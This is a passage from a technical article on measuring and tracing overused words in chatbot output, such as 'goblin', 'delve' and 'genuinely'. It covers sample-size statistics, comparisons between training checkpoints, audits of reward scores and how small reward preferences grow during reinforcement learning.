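n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is the old incidence and p₂ the new one, and 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which comes from the chosen risks of error. With p₁ = 0.0005 and p₂ = 0.001,

n = 7.85 × 0.00149875 ÷ 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000.

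The investigator therefore needs about 94,000 responses in total, of which only around 70 would contain the word. If the investigator already knows the older model's incidence precisely, for instance from months of traffic, about 20,000 responses from the new model are enough.

These figures assume independent responses. If each conversation supplies m responses, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same conversation, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten responses per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 89,000 responses from each model.

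Bigger changes take far fewer responses to detect. A 40-fold rise from the same starting point, like the one OpenAI saw under the Nerdy personality, would show up in a few hundred responses. Choosing prompts that bring out the word also reduces the number needed. If the word appears in one of every 50 answers to requests for a metaphor, about 1,100 answers per model are enough to detect a doubling. That result applies to metaphor requests and may not hold for ordinary traffic.

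The size of a study therefore limits which habits it can measure. Clark and colleagues collected 1,428 chat replies from 12 models, which is plenty for measuring a grammatical construction that appears every few sentences. A word that appears in one of every 2,000 replies would probably occur once or not at all in that collection.

A count of zero needs the same caution. When a word is absent from n independent responses, its true incidence could still be as high as about 3/n. MiMo V2.5 Pro swore in none of its 198 runs, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, still far below the newer model's 9.6%. Vals AI found no swearing in any of the 44 models released before July 16, 2026, but set aside 23 because they had supplied too little reasoning to judge. The other 21 had none in 38,080 runs, which is much stronger evidence that the swearing is new.

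### Finding tics that nobody has noticed

These methods require the investigator to already have a word to count. OpenAI had one because a researcher had come across mentions of goblins. To find overused words that no one has noticed yet, an investigator can compare two collections of text and rank every word by how unevenly it is spread between them.

A common score is the log-odds ratio. If a word occurs a times among A words of the model's text and b times among B words of the baseline, the score is

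ln[(a + 0.5) ÷ (A − a + 0.5)] − ln[(b + 0.5) ÷ (B − b + 0.5)].

Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the model text or the baseline. The score is noisy for rare words, so the ranking normally uses z, the score divided by its standard error. The standard error is roughly √(1/(a + 0.5) + 1/(b + 0.5)). Three invented words, each counted in a million words of model text and a million words of baseline, show why both the score and z are useful.

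| Uses in the model's text | Uses in the baseline | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 60,000 | 58,000 | 0.04 | 6.2 |

The word with three uses has the highest ratio, but that could easily be due to chance. The word with 60,000 uses has the highest z but is only about 3% more frequent, a difference no reader would notice. The word with 40 uses is the best candidate, but it ranks first only if the investigator sets a minimum for both the ratio and z. Counting the responses that contain a word is also safer than counting its uses, because a single response stuck in a loop can repeat any word enough times to rank it first.

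Kobak and colleagues did without a collection of model text altogether. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated, for each word and year, the share of abstracts that contained it. They then projected what the share in 2024 would have been had earlier trends continued:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max[p(2022) − p(2021), 0].

The projection leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have influenced that year's abstracts. A word in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022 would have a projected share q of 0.16% in 2024. If its actual share p were 0.80%, the excess gap p − q would be 0.64 percentage points and the excess ratio p/q would be 5. The ratio picks out rare words, such as "delves", which had a ratio of 28.0. The gap picks out common ones, such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected.

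Using their thresholds, Kobak and colleagues found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. A new subject also raises word counts ("zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017), so they labelled each word as content or style without seeing which year it came from. The excess words from the pandemic were almost all content words, whereas 379 of the 454 in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

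An investigator can't use this method to determine which model a word came from, or whether a person picked it up from chatbot prose and wrote it without a model's help. The method is good for listing candidate words, which the investigator then has to look for in the output of particular models. Applying the same two measures to successive versions of one chatbot answering the same prompts would show which words each version had added.

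Word lists still miss unusual phrases made of ordinary words. Clark and colleagues therefore counted unattested pairs, consecutive words that never occur together in a large reference collection, per 1,000 pairs. In one of their examples of such wording, Claude Opus 5 wrote during a coding session that every test "was verified red against the original", and it used that wording four times in the conversation. Within the OLMo 3 family, the excess of unattested pairs over the translated text grew from the base model to the instruction-following model to the reasoning model.

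An unattested pair may be a product name, a typing error or a new figure of speech that the model never uses again, rather than a tic. The measure gives an overall rate of odd wording. To find individual tics, an investigator would have to sort the pairs by how many separate conversations they recur in. The rate also depends on the reference collection, because a small or old one makes more pairs look new.

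Another option is to count how often the same word or phrase fills a particular position in the text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) does this mainly for characters' names, but also for the first four words of a story. The most common opening made up 2.7–4.4% of all openings for the typical model and 22% for the most repetitive one. This method doesn't require a list of suspected words, but someone has to choose which position to examine.

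Any search of this kind tests so many words that some will stand out by chance. Kobak and colleagues examined 26,657 words for 2024. With a 5% risk of a false alarm for each word, a search of that size would produce about 1,300 candidates even if there were no real differences. Chance has little effect with more than a million abstracts a year, but it can dominate a comparison of a few thousand chats. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidates in one sample and testing them in another. About 67 of the 1,300 false candidates would also pass a second test at the 5% level, so that test should be stricter, for example by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates. The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of how much each word is overused, because the top words in the first sample ranked highly partly by chance. The two samples should come from different conversations, because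 otherwise a single chat about goblins could raise the word's count in both.

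## Which stage of training introduced the word?

Once investigators can count a suspect word reliably, they compare how often it appears in output from the checkpoints before and after each stage of training. Commercial developers rarely release these checkpoints, so nearly all the public evidence comes from open models. Even researchers studying ChatGPT's use of "delve" had to use Meta's Llama as a stand-in.

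### Counting the word at each checkpoint

The investigator gives every checkpoint the same prompts, generates the same number of answers from each with the same settings, and compares how often the word appears. The temperature setting needs particular care because it controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At a low temperature, a rare word may never appear, even if training has made it ten times as probable.

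*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3 hardly ever wrote "wait" in answers to maths problems after pretraining, but wrote it about four times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training.

It helps to have a checkpoint from every stage, because one stage can partly undo another. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock statements that chatbots make about themselves through OLMo 2, whose developers released separate checkpoints after SFT and after DPO. SFT made the model talk about itself as an AI by default, and DPO then suppressed its claims to be conscious. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown just the combined effect.

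Small changes in frequency are much harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five open model families and counted uses of the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". It became more frequent in all seven steps they could compare, five from base model to SFT and two from SFT to DPO. However, the largest rise was only 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, or about one extra use per 60,000. When they excluded answers that had hit the length limit, OLMo 2's frequency fell after SFT instead of rising.

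Most of these models didn't overuse the construction. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in the human texts and 2.4 to 8.7 in the five commercial models. The open models may therefore lack whatever made it so common in the commercial ones.

The preference data also explain less than they first seemed to. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the share of Chinese text, answers with the construction were about as likely to be preferred as answers without it. The odds ratios were 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2 (1 means no difference), with wide margins of error.

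### Giving both checkpoints the same text

The comparison is least reliable between the base model (the model at the end of pretraining) and the SFT model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and Šekrst points out that it may continue a question with another question. It may also repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. If it uses "delve" less than the chatbot does, that may be because it never wrote an answer.

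The prompt format is a further problem. Chatbots are built to use a chat template, a set of markers that show whose turn it is to speak, which base models have usually not learned. Peng and colleagues gave the base models a plain question-and-answer layout and the others their own templates, so the format changed along with the parameters. The format can have a large effect. When Šekrst removed the template, the fine-tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model did. That study used small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, but a researcher can easily check a model of any size by running the later checkpoint once with its template and once with the base model's layout.

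The shared-prefix test avoids most of these difficulties. The investigator takes a question and the beginning of an answer, gives the same text to both checkpoints, and reads off the probability that each assigns to the word as the next one. For a word w after a question q and a partial answer a, the change is

D = ln[P_after(w | q, a) ÷ P_before(w | q, a)].

If the model's vocabulary splits the word into several tokens, the investigator multiplies their probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose a partial answer ends with "the bug hides in the cache like a little". If the probability of "goblin" as the next word is 0.02% before SFT and 1% after it, SFT has made the word 50 times as likely at that point, and D is 3.9. The investigator then averages D over many partial answers.

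Giving a base model part of an answer to continue is fairer because pretraining taught it to continue text, and the result doesn't depend on whether it responds to a question with an answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that, given the same text, base models and their chatbot versions rank the same token first at most positions. Where they differ, the token is usually stylistic, such as a transitional word or part of a safety disclaimer. The differences are larger near the start of an answer, when the base model has little text to go on, so very short partial answers are still somewhat unfair to it.

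The test also needs much less text than counting uses of the word in sampled responses. Counting took about 47,000 responses from each model to detect a doubling from one use in 2,000 responses. With this test, the investigator can read the word's probability directly, even when the word is very unlikely, so the main remaining uncertainty is whether the chosen partial answers are typical.

The choice of text used to compare the base model and the chatbot can bias the result. In the version that *Nudging* (2024) describes, the chatbot writes the whole answer and both models then predict every token of it. A position counts as changed by training if the chatbot's most likely token is not among the base model's top three. This works for finding general differences in style, but it could miss a rare word that is never the chatbot's most likely token. The chatbot's own answers may also contain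 phrasing that makes the words it often uses more likely to come next. Partial answers written by people, or by both models in equal numbers, would be more neutral.

Comparing the models after a shared prefix can also miss a real increase in the word's use. Suppose the base model writes a comparison with "like a little" in 1% of its answers and the chatbot does so in 10%, and both then choose "goblin" 1% of the time. The chatbot uses the word ten times as often, yet after "like a little" the two probabilities are identical. Training made comparisons more frequent, but the shared prefix already contains one. Investigators therefore need to measure both incidence and D. A rise in incidence without a rise in D suggests that the model has picked up a broader habit, such as making more comparisons, that gives the word more chances to appear.

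### "Delve" and the Llama comparisons

Juzek and Ward's two studies of "delve" and similar words used versions of both methods. In the first, they searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in published abstracts, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

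To see whether ChatGPT was merely repeating its training text, researchers measured how often "delves" appeared in four large collections: arXiv abstracts, biomedical abstracts, Wikipedia, and a corpus of mostly news. It occurred at most 3.2 times per million words in any of them, so ChatGPT was probably not just matching the word's frequency in ordinary writing. The check can't rule out the example responses used in SFT as the source, because OpenAI has not released them.

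Next, they gave the human and ChatGPT abstracts to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and measured per-word entropy, which they describe as how "surprised" the model is by a text. They repeated this with two later Llama generations.

| Model | Base, human text | Base, ChatGPT text | Chat, human text | Chat, ChatGPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.616 | 1.633 | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 | 1.862 | 1.928 | 1.174 | 1.165 |
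| Llama 3.1 | 1.854 | 1.838 | 1.731 | 1.653 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder for Llama 2's base version to predict than the human-written ones, but clearly easier for its chat version. Fine-tuning and human feedback apparently moved Llama 2 towards ChatGPT's style. In the two later generations of Llama, the shift was in the same direction but less than half as large.

This is close to a shared-prefix test, since both versions read identical text, but it scores all the words together. As Juzek and Ward acknowledge, ChatGPT's abstracts may have been easier for the chat version to predict because of their sentence structure, not because of "delve". Entropy, as usually defined, also measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, regardless of which word actually follows. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to the 21 words where they occur would have been a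 more direct test.

In the second study, published in August 2025, Juzek and Ward gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to complete. This task is a good compromise for a base model, which only has to continue the text. The base version wrote 2.3 million words and the tuned version 2.2 million. The tuned version used 28 of 32 words that other researchers had already identified as overused by chatbots significantly more often than the base version did. It used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base version.

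Some of the largest percentage increases are based on very little data. "Nuanced" rose by 8,342%, but its base rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses. "Radar" is also near the top of the list, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the tuned version kept mentioning it.

The larger problem is that Meta used both SFT and DPO to turn the base version into the tuned one, along with training for safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward attribute the words to human feedback partly because they know of no evidence that the other steps cause overuse. That is a weak reason, since few people had looked. Peng and colleagues later found that the construction they studied also became more common after SFT. The comparison shows that most of these words became more common at some point after pretraining. Repeating it on OLMo 2, which has separate SFT and DPO checkpoints,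 would show how much each stage added.

### What the raters preferred

If human feedback taught the words, raters should prefer texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested this in both studies, with mixed results.

In the first experiment, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. After exclusions, 607 relevant ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, though the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). When "delve" was in the first sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the words about 52% of the time, which is too close to an even split to be meaningful with so few ratings. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had heard that "delve" was a sign of AI writing. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to include particular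 words made some of the abstracts worse.

The second experiment was larger and better designed. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and Juzek and Ward picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed as much as possible in their use of typical chatbot words. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

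Juzek and Ward call that preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they cover only 30 pairs and people rating the same pair tend to agree. A second analysis allows for this, but its z-score of 33.2 compares the average of 0.524 with zero, when raters with no preference would average 0.5. The score implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and the 95% range is roughly 49% to 55%. A slight preference remains the best estimate, but the experiment doesn't rule out that there was none.

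The raters may also have recognised some of the words. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", 46.6% chose it, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The popular explanation is that the word came from human feedback given by annotators in Africa, as the journalist Alex Hern suggested in April 2024. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarised the argument: companies like OpenAI often outsource the rating of responses to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and the raters may have passed on their preferences. Willison called it "a pretty solid theory".

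This can be true only if people from those countries supplied much of the feedback for ChatGPT, which is likely but unconfirmed. In the radio interview *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (Science Friday, 2025), Ward said that the raters were probably in the Global South but that companies don't publish the details.

"Delve" must also be more common in the raters' English than elsewhere. Juzek and Ward looked for such a difference in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and didn't find one. This is weak evidence, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. In the news corpus, the four forms of "delve" together occurred about four times per million words. If Nigerian writers used them twice as often, a million-word collection would contain about eight uses instead of four, a difference that chance could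 easily produce or hide.

Finally, the raters must have preferred answers with "delve" strongly enough to change the model, and nobody has tested this on African raters. The participants who saw "delve" were Indian, and they tended to reject it. To avoid the backlash against the original 21 words, Juzek and Ward had sensibly removed every abstract containing any of them, so the mostly African participants in the second experiment never saw "delve".

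It would be hard to fill the gap with a new experiment, since raters today may know the word's reputation. The ratings that OpenAI collected before ChatGPT's release would be far better evidence, especially with a record of where each rater lived, but they aren't public. Those ratings might also show that nationality mattered little. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters hurrying through unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which could happen in any country. They also suggest that age may play a role, since feedback workers tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The African-annotator theory is plausible, but there is so far very little evidence that African annotators in particular were responsible.

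### "Genuinely" in Claude

Claude's frequent use of "genuinely" is even harder to trace, because Anthropic releases no intermediate checkpoints. An obvious possible source is Claude's constitution, a long description of the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have, published in January 2026. The words "genuine" and "genuinely" appear in it 46 times. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process", and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that the company uses it at various stages of training.

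Claude could have learned the word from the constitution in several ways. It may have trained on the text itself, or on examples written by another model that had been given the text. A model that graded Claude's answers against the constitution may also have favoured answers that sounded like it. Anthropic could check this by having the grading model score the same answer with and without the word. The 46 uses are weak evidence on their own, because the constitution discusses honesty and care at length and "genuine" is sometimes the right word for those subjects.

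Some users remember noticing the habit before the constitution came out, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. These are recollections, not word counts. Even if they are accurate, the constitution could still have introduced the word, because its acknowledgements mention a draft from fall 2025 and Anthropic may have trained earlier models on earlier versions.

Claude may already have overused "genuinely" and put it into the document, from which later models could then have learned it. According to the same acknowledgements, several Claude models gave feedback on drafts, and "in many cases they provided first-draft text". The human authors may also just like the word, or some other part of training may reward sounding sincere. A few users say that Gemini and GPT-5 overuse it too. If they are right, at least part of the cause is probably not specific to Anthropic.

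Anthropic evidently knows about the habit but does not appear to have explained it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page, which lists the prompts for Claude's website and apps, shows the instruction against the word in the February 2026 prompts for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The instruction is missing from the January prompt for Opus 4.5 and the April prompt for Opus 4.7, but Willison saw it in Claude's prompt again in September. The page gives no reason for these changes. The prompts don't apply to Claude's programming interface, so outsiders can use that to count how often the word appears without the instruction.

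Two measurements would do much to distinguish the explanations. The first is how often the word appears in the output of Claude models from before Anthropic began drafting the constitution. For the second, Anthropic would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the published constitution and one with a version that expresses the same ideas without the word, and compare how often each copy uses the word.

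| Explanation | Models from before the document | Copy trained on the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| The document introduced the habit | Normal use | Uses the word much less |
| Claude put the word into the document, which had no further effect | Already overuse it | No change |
| Claude put the word into the document, which then strengthened the habit | Already overuse it | Uses the word somewhat less |
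| Another part of training caused the habit | Depends on when that part began | No change |

It is easier to start with the old models, if they are still available. If they use the word normally, Claude probably didn't bring an existing habit to the first draft. The retraining experiment needs more care. If Anthropic has a current Claude model write training examples from the edited constitution, it may put "genuinely" back in. The two copies could then turn out alike even if the document had caused the habit, so Anthropic would also have to remove the word from the examples for the edited copy.

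## Does a reward score favour the word, and how much does that matter?

When a word becomes more common during reinforcement learning, anyone who has the rollouts and their scores can check whether the scores favoured it. OpenAI did this for "goblin" and "gremlin" but published only the direction of the preference, not its size. The size matters because a preference too weak for most readers to notice can still make a rare word common, and a strong one may have no effect if that score has little weight in the total reward.

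### Auditing the scores

The investigator groups the saved rollouts by prompt, splits each group into responses with and without the word, and sets aside any prompt whose responses all fall on one side. For each remaining prompt, the uplift is

u = (mean score of responses with the word) − (mean score of responses without it).

A dataset's reward uplift is the average of u over its prompts. Its margin of error comes from resampling whole prompts, just as the margin of error for incidence comes from resampling conversations.

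If the answers aren't grouped by prompt, an uplift can appear even when the word makes no difference to the score. Suppose 6 of 8 answers to a folklore question mention goblins, and all 8 score 0.80, while 1 of 8 answers to a tax question mentions goblins, and all 8 score 0.50. When pooled, the answers with goblins average 0.76 and the rest 0.57, an apparent uplift of 0.19, even though the uplift within each prompt is zero.

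When a word is rare, few prompts have responses both with and without it to compare. If 0.1% of responses contain the word and each prompt has 16 rollouts, about 1.6% of prompts will have at least one response that contains it. A run with 10,000 prompts therefore gives around 160 comparisons, nearly all between one response with the word and 15 without it. The average of those comparisons has a standard error of about 8% of the typical spread of scores within a prompt, so the audit would often miss an uplift smaller than a quarter of that spread. Later rollouts contain more uses of the word, but early ones are better evidence of how the habit started.

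The investigator then repeats the audit for each component of the reward, since developers often add several scores. If the total reward is a weighted sum, its uplift is the same weighted sum of the components' uplifts. Suppose a personality score has an uplift of 0.30 and a weight of 0.1, while a correctness score has an uplift of −0.04 and a weight of 0.9. The total uplift is 0.030 − 0.036 = −0.006. The personality score favours the word, yet training on the total would make the word slightly rarer. OpenAI's post doesn't give the weight of the Nerdy score.

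### Does the score favour the word or the style?

Even among answers to the same prompt, those that mention goblins may score higher because they are funnier, longer or livelier, rather than because of the word itself. To test the word's effect, researchers can add or remove it, keep everything else the same, and score both versions. Scoring several edits of one sentence can show what the score responds to. The scores here are invented.

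| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| The bug hides in the cache like a little goblin | 0.80 |
| The bug hides in the cache like a little raccoon | 0.79 |
| The bug hides in the cache like a lost sock | 0.72 |
| The bug is in the cache | 0.60 |

Of the 0.20 difference in score between the first and last versions, 0.12 comes from having a playful image, 0.07 from the image being a creature and 0.01 from the creature being a goblin. With scores like these, penalising "goblin" would mostly make the model switch to other creatures, such as raccoons. It is best to add the word to answers that lack it as well as remove it from answers that have it, because removing any word from a sentence built around it may make the sentence worse.

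Changing an answer's whole style requires a language model to rewrite it, and the rewrite may also fix the grammar or smooth the wording. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both versions had any polish that rewriting added.

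They tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one answer edited to add jargon, exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". For 100 pairs per feature, they compared the choices of four open reward models and three commercial chatbots with the majority view of three human judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and the reward models disagreed with it in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with the human choices.

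The reward models' training data showed these preferences only weakly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the usual training magnifies small imbalances in the data. They also fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, which cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Changing the data therefore changed the models' preferences, but it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement.

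Regression is a cheaper alternative to editing. The investigator labels each response for the word and for other features that might affect the score, then fits

score = a + b₁ × (contains the word) + b₂ × (is playful) + … + error,

with a separate a for each prompt. The coefficient b₁ estimates the uplift among equally playful answers. However, it adjusts only for features that someone thought to label, and it will be imprecise if nearly every answer with the word is playful.

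*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an open reward model, using 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had released. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 19 features. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text 0.81 points higher than other text, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In an earlier version of the reward model, from before it trained on Anthropic's pairs, the coefficients were −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. So the Anthropic data taught the model to reward harmlessness and weakened its existing preference for eloquence. The same before-and-after comparison could show which preference dataset, if any, taught a reward model to favour "goblin".

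In 26% of the pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, since GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the same pairs often differed. Either way, preference data don't reliably show which answers a reward model will score higher, so the scores themselves are worth auditing.

### Finding preferences that nobody suspected

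All of these tests start with a word that is already under suspicion. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

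One small reward model scored "sonder" at 4.22, just below "love" at 4.34 and far above the average token at about −5.3. The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by's life is as rich as one's own. "Sonder" was also one of the few answers that scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst, along with evasive answers such as "depends". Its high scores must therefore have come from something other than how well it fit the question, and a chatbot trained to raise those scores might well start to overuse the word.

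Another reward model from the same developer, built on Llama instead of Gemma, ranked "freedom" above "love". Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base model agreed slightly more than their scores on a standard benchmark would predict. They infer that reward models inherit some quirks from pretraining, so a chatbot's habit could come from the pretraining of a different model. For the same reason, an open reward model is a poor substitute for OpenAI's.

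Most of the ten models also gave higher scores to more common words. After adjusting for whether a word's meaning was positive or negative, this link was weaker for two of the three questions, but it remained significant in eight models for "the worst thing ever". A general bias toward common words would work against "goblin", so it can't explain the habit.

One-word answers are unusual, and a word that scores well alone may not score well in a paragraph. To adapt the search, an investigator could take a real answer with a comparison that starts "like a little", try every token in the next position, and score each completed answer. Repeating this for a few hundred answers would produce a list of the words that tend to score highest in that position.

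In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched the preference data instead. For each pair of responses, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

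In votes from the comparison site LMArena, Markdown formatting raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, but the annotators of two other datasets disliked them. If a developer trains on a mixture of datasets, the balance between them may therefore determine whether playful words spread.

This method would probably miss a preference for a single word. One "goblin" hardly changes the numerical summary of a whole answer, and 32 features are too few for the word to get its own. The features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict about people's choices, so a preference for particular words could be in the rest. A successor, *From Weights to Words* (2026), covers how to express in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred, and how to edit it.

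### How a small uplift becomes a large habit

Reinforcement learning for chatbots often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which grows as the two models assign more different probabilities to the same responses. Training then tries to maximise

(average score) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x, the best possible solution gives each response y the probability

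π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of using a word are the total probability of responses with the word divided by that of responses without it, so Z(x) cancels. If the word adds u to the score and the scores of the two groups are otherwise spread in the same way, the odds are exp(u/β) times the odds under π₀.

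Suppose the word starts at an incidence of 0.1%, the uplift is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The odds then rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the incidence reaches about 2%. Other uplifts would give very different results.

| Uplift | How often a rater would choose the version with the word | Odds multiplied by | Final incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.7 | 0.27% |
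| 0.3 | 57.4% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 148 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 1,097 | 52% |

The second column uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning preferences into scores. The chance of choosing one response over another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in their scores. Few people reading pairs of answers would notice a 57–43 preference for "goblin", but it is enough to make the word 20 times as common.

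The same arithmetic applies to Juzek and Ward's rating experiment, in which raters preferred typical chatbot words 52.4% of the time. That preference corresponds to an uplift of about 0.10, which multiplies the odds by 2.6 at a β of 0.1. But the margin of error runs from roughly 49% to 55%, which corresponds to anything from a one-third fall in the odds to a sevenfold rise, so the experiment is too small to settle whether human feedback caused the overuse.

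For "goblin", the 40-fold rise under the Nerdy personality would require a reward uplift of about 3.7 times β. If β is 0.1, that uplift corresponds to a preference of 59 to 41. The reward therefore didn't need to be strong to produce the rise OpenAI saw, but this doesn't prove that the actual reward was strong enough.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and some use a very small β or none at all. Halving β to 0.05 in the main example would raise the final incidence from 2% to 29%. Reward models also score on different scales. In the one-word test by Christian and colleagues, the standard deviation across tokens was about 3.5 for one reward model and 0.18 for another, so an uplift of 0.3 would be negligible in the first and large in the second. An audit should report the uplift with β and the spread of scores.

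Some training methods also rescale the scores. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model according to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The update then depends on each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation).

Suppose seven of eight answers score 1.00 and the eighth, which mentions a goblin, scores 1.01. The mean is 1.00125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if the eighth answer had scored 2.00.

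This effect is strongest on easy prompts, where the answers would otherwise tie. If four of the eight answers were wrong and scored 0, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and the extra 0.01 would add only about 0.02 to an answer's advantage. An audit that averages raw scores would not show this difference between easy and hard prompts.

Some implementations skip the division or divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, which largely removes the problem. OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used. If that algorithm rescaled scores within each group, a small but consistent preference could have had a large effect, and the share of datasets with a positive uplift (76.2%) would be more informative than it first appears.

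### Growth, chance and missing uplift

The optimum shows where training is heading but not how fast. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how training can narrow a model's strategies, derives an equation in which each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its current value, plus random noise. The paper calls this "replicator-like", after equations that biologists use for competing variants in a population. In the simplest case, where updating one response has no side effects on others, adding up all the responses with the word gives

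change in p ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × u,

where p is the word's incidence and η is the size of the training step. If η × u is 0.01, the odds of the word grow by about 1% per step. The word would take around 300 steps to get from 0.1% to 2%, and around 1,000 if it started at one in a million. At that rate the model might never produce it during the run, in which case no reward could strengthen it.

The u in this equation is the uplift in ordinary rollouts, not in edited pairs. If a score rewards only playfulness, but playful answers mention goblins more often, the word will still spread. Movva and colleagues similarly point out that a model can learn a feature from preference data even if that feature did not influence people's choices. An audit of ordinary rollouts is therefore better for predicting whether a word will spread, while the editing test is better for finding which part of the score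 to fix.

Chance can also determine which habit a model develops. For a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained a small chatbot with GRPO in 60 separate runs, using the same prompts in the same order (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*). The reward was the score from 0 to 9 that the model gave each of its own answers, without any criteria. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some wrote about bliss or loyalty to "the Party", one produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words, and one called its own work "a full Band 10/10".

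Zhong did 30 runs with each of two wordings of the request for a mark, so only the random seed differed within each set. The model marked its own output, which probably exaggerated the variety, because its standard changed as it trained, whereas a separate reward model would have stayed fixed. Still, small early differences can grow, which Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If OpenAI repeated its training with the same rewards, the new model might favour a different playful word.

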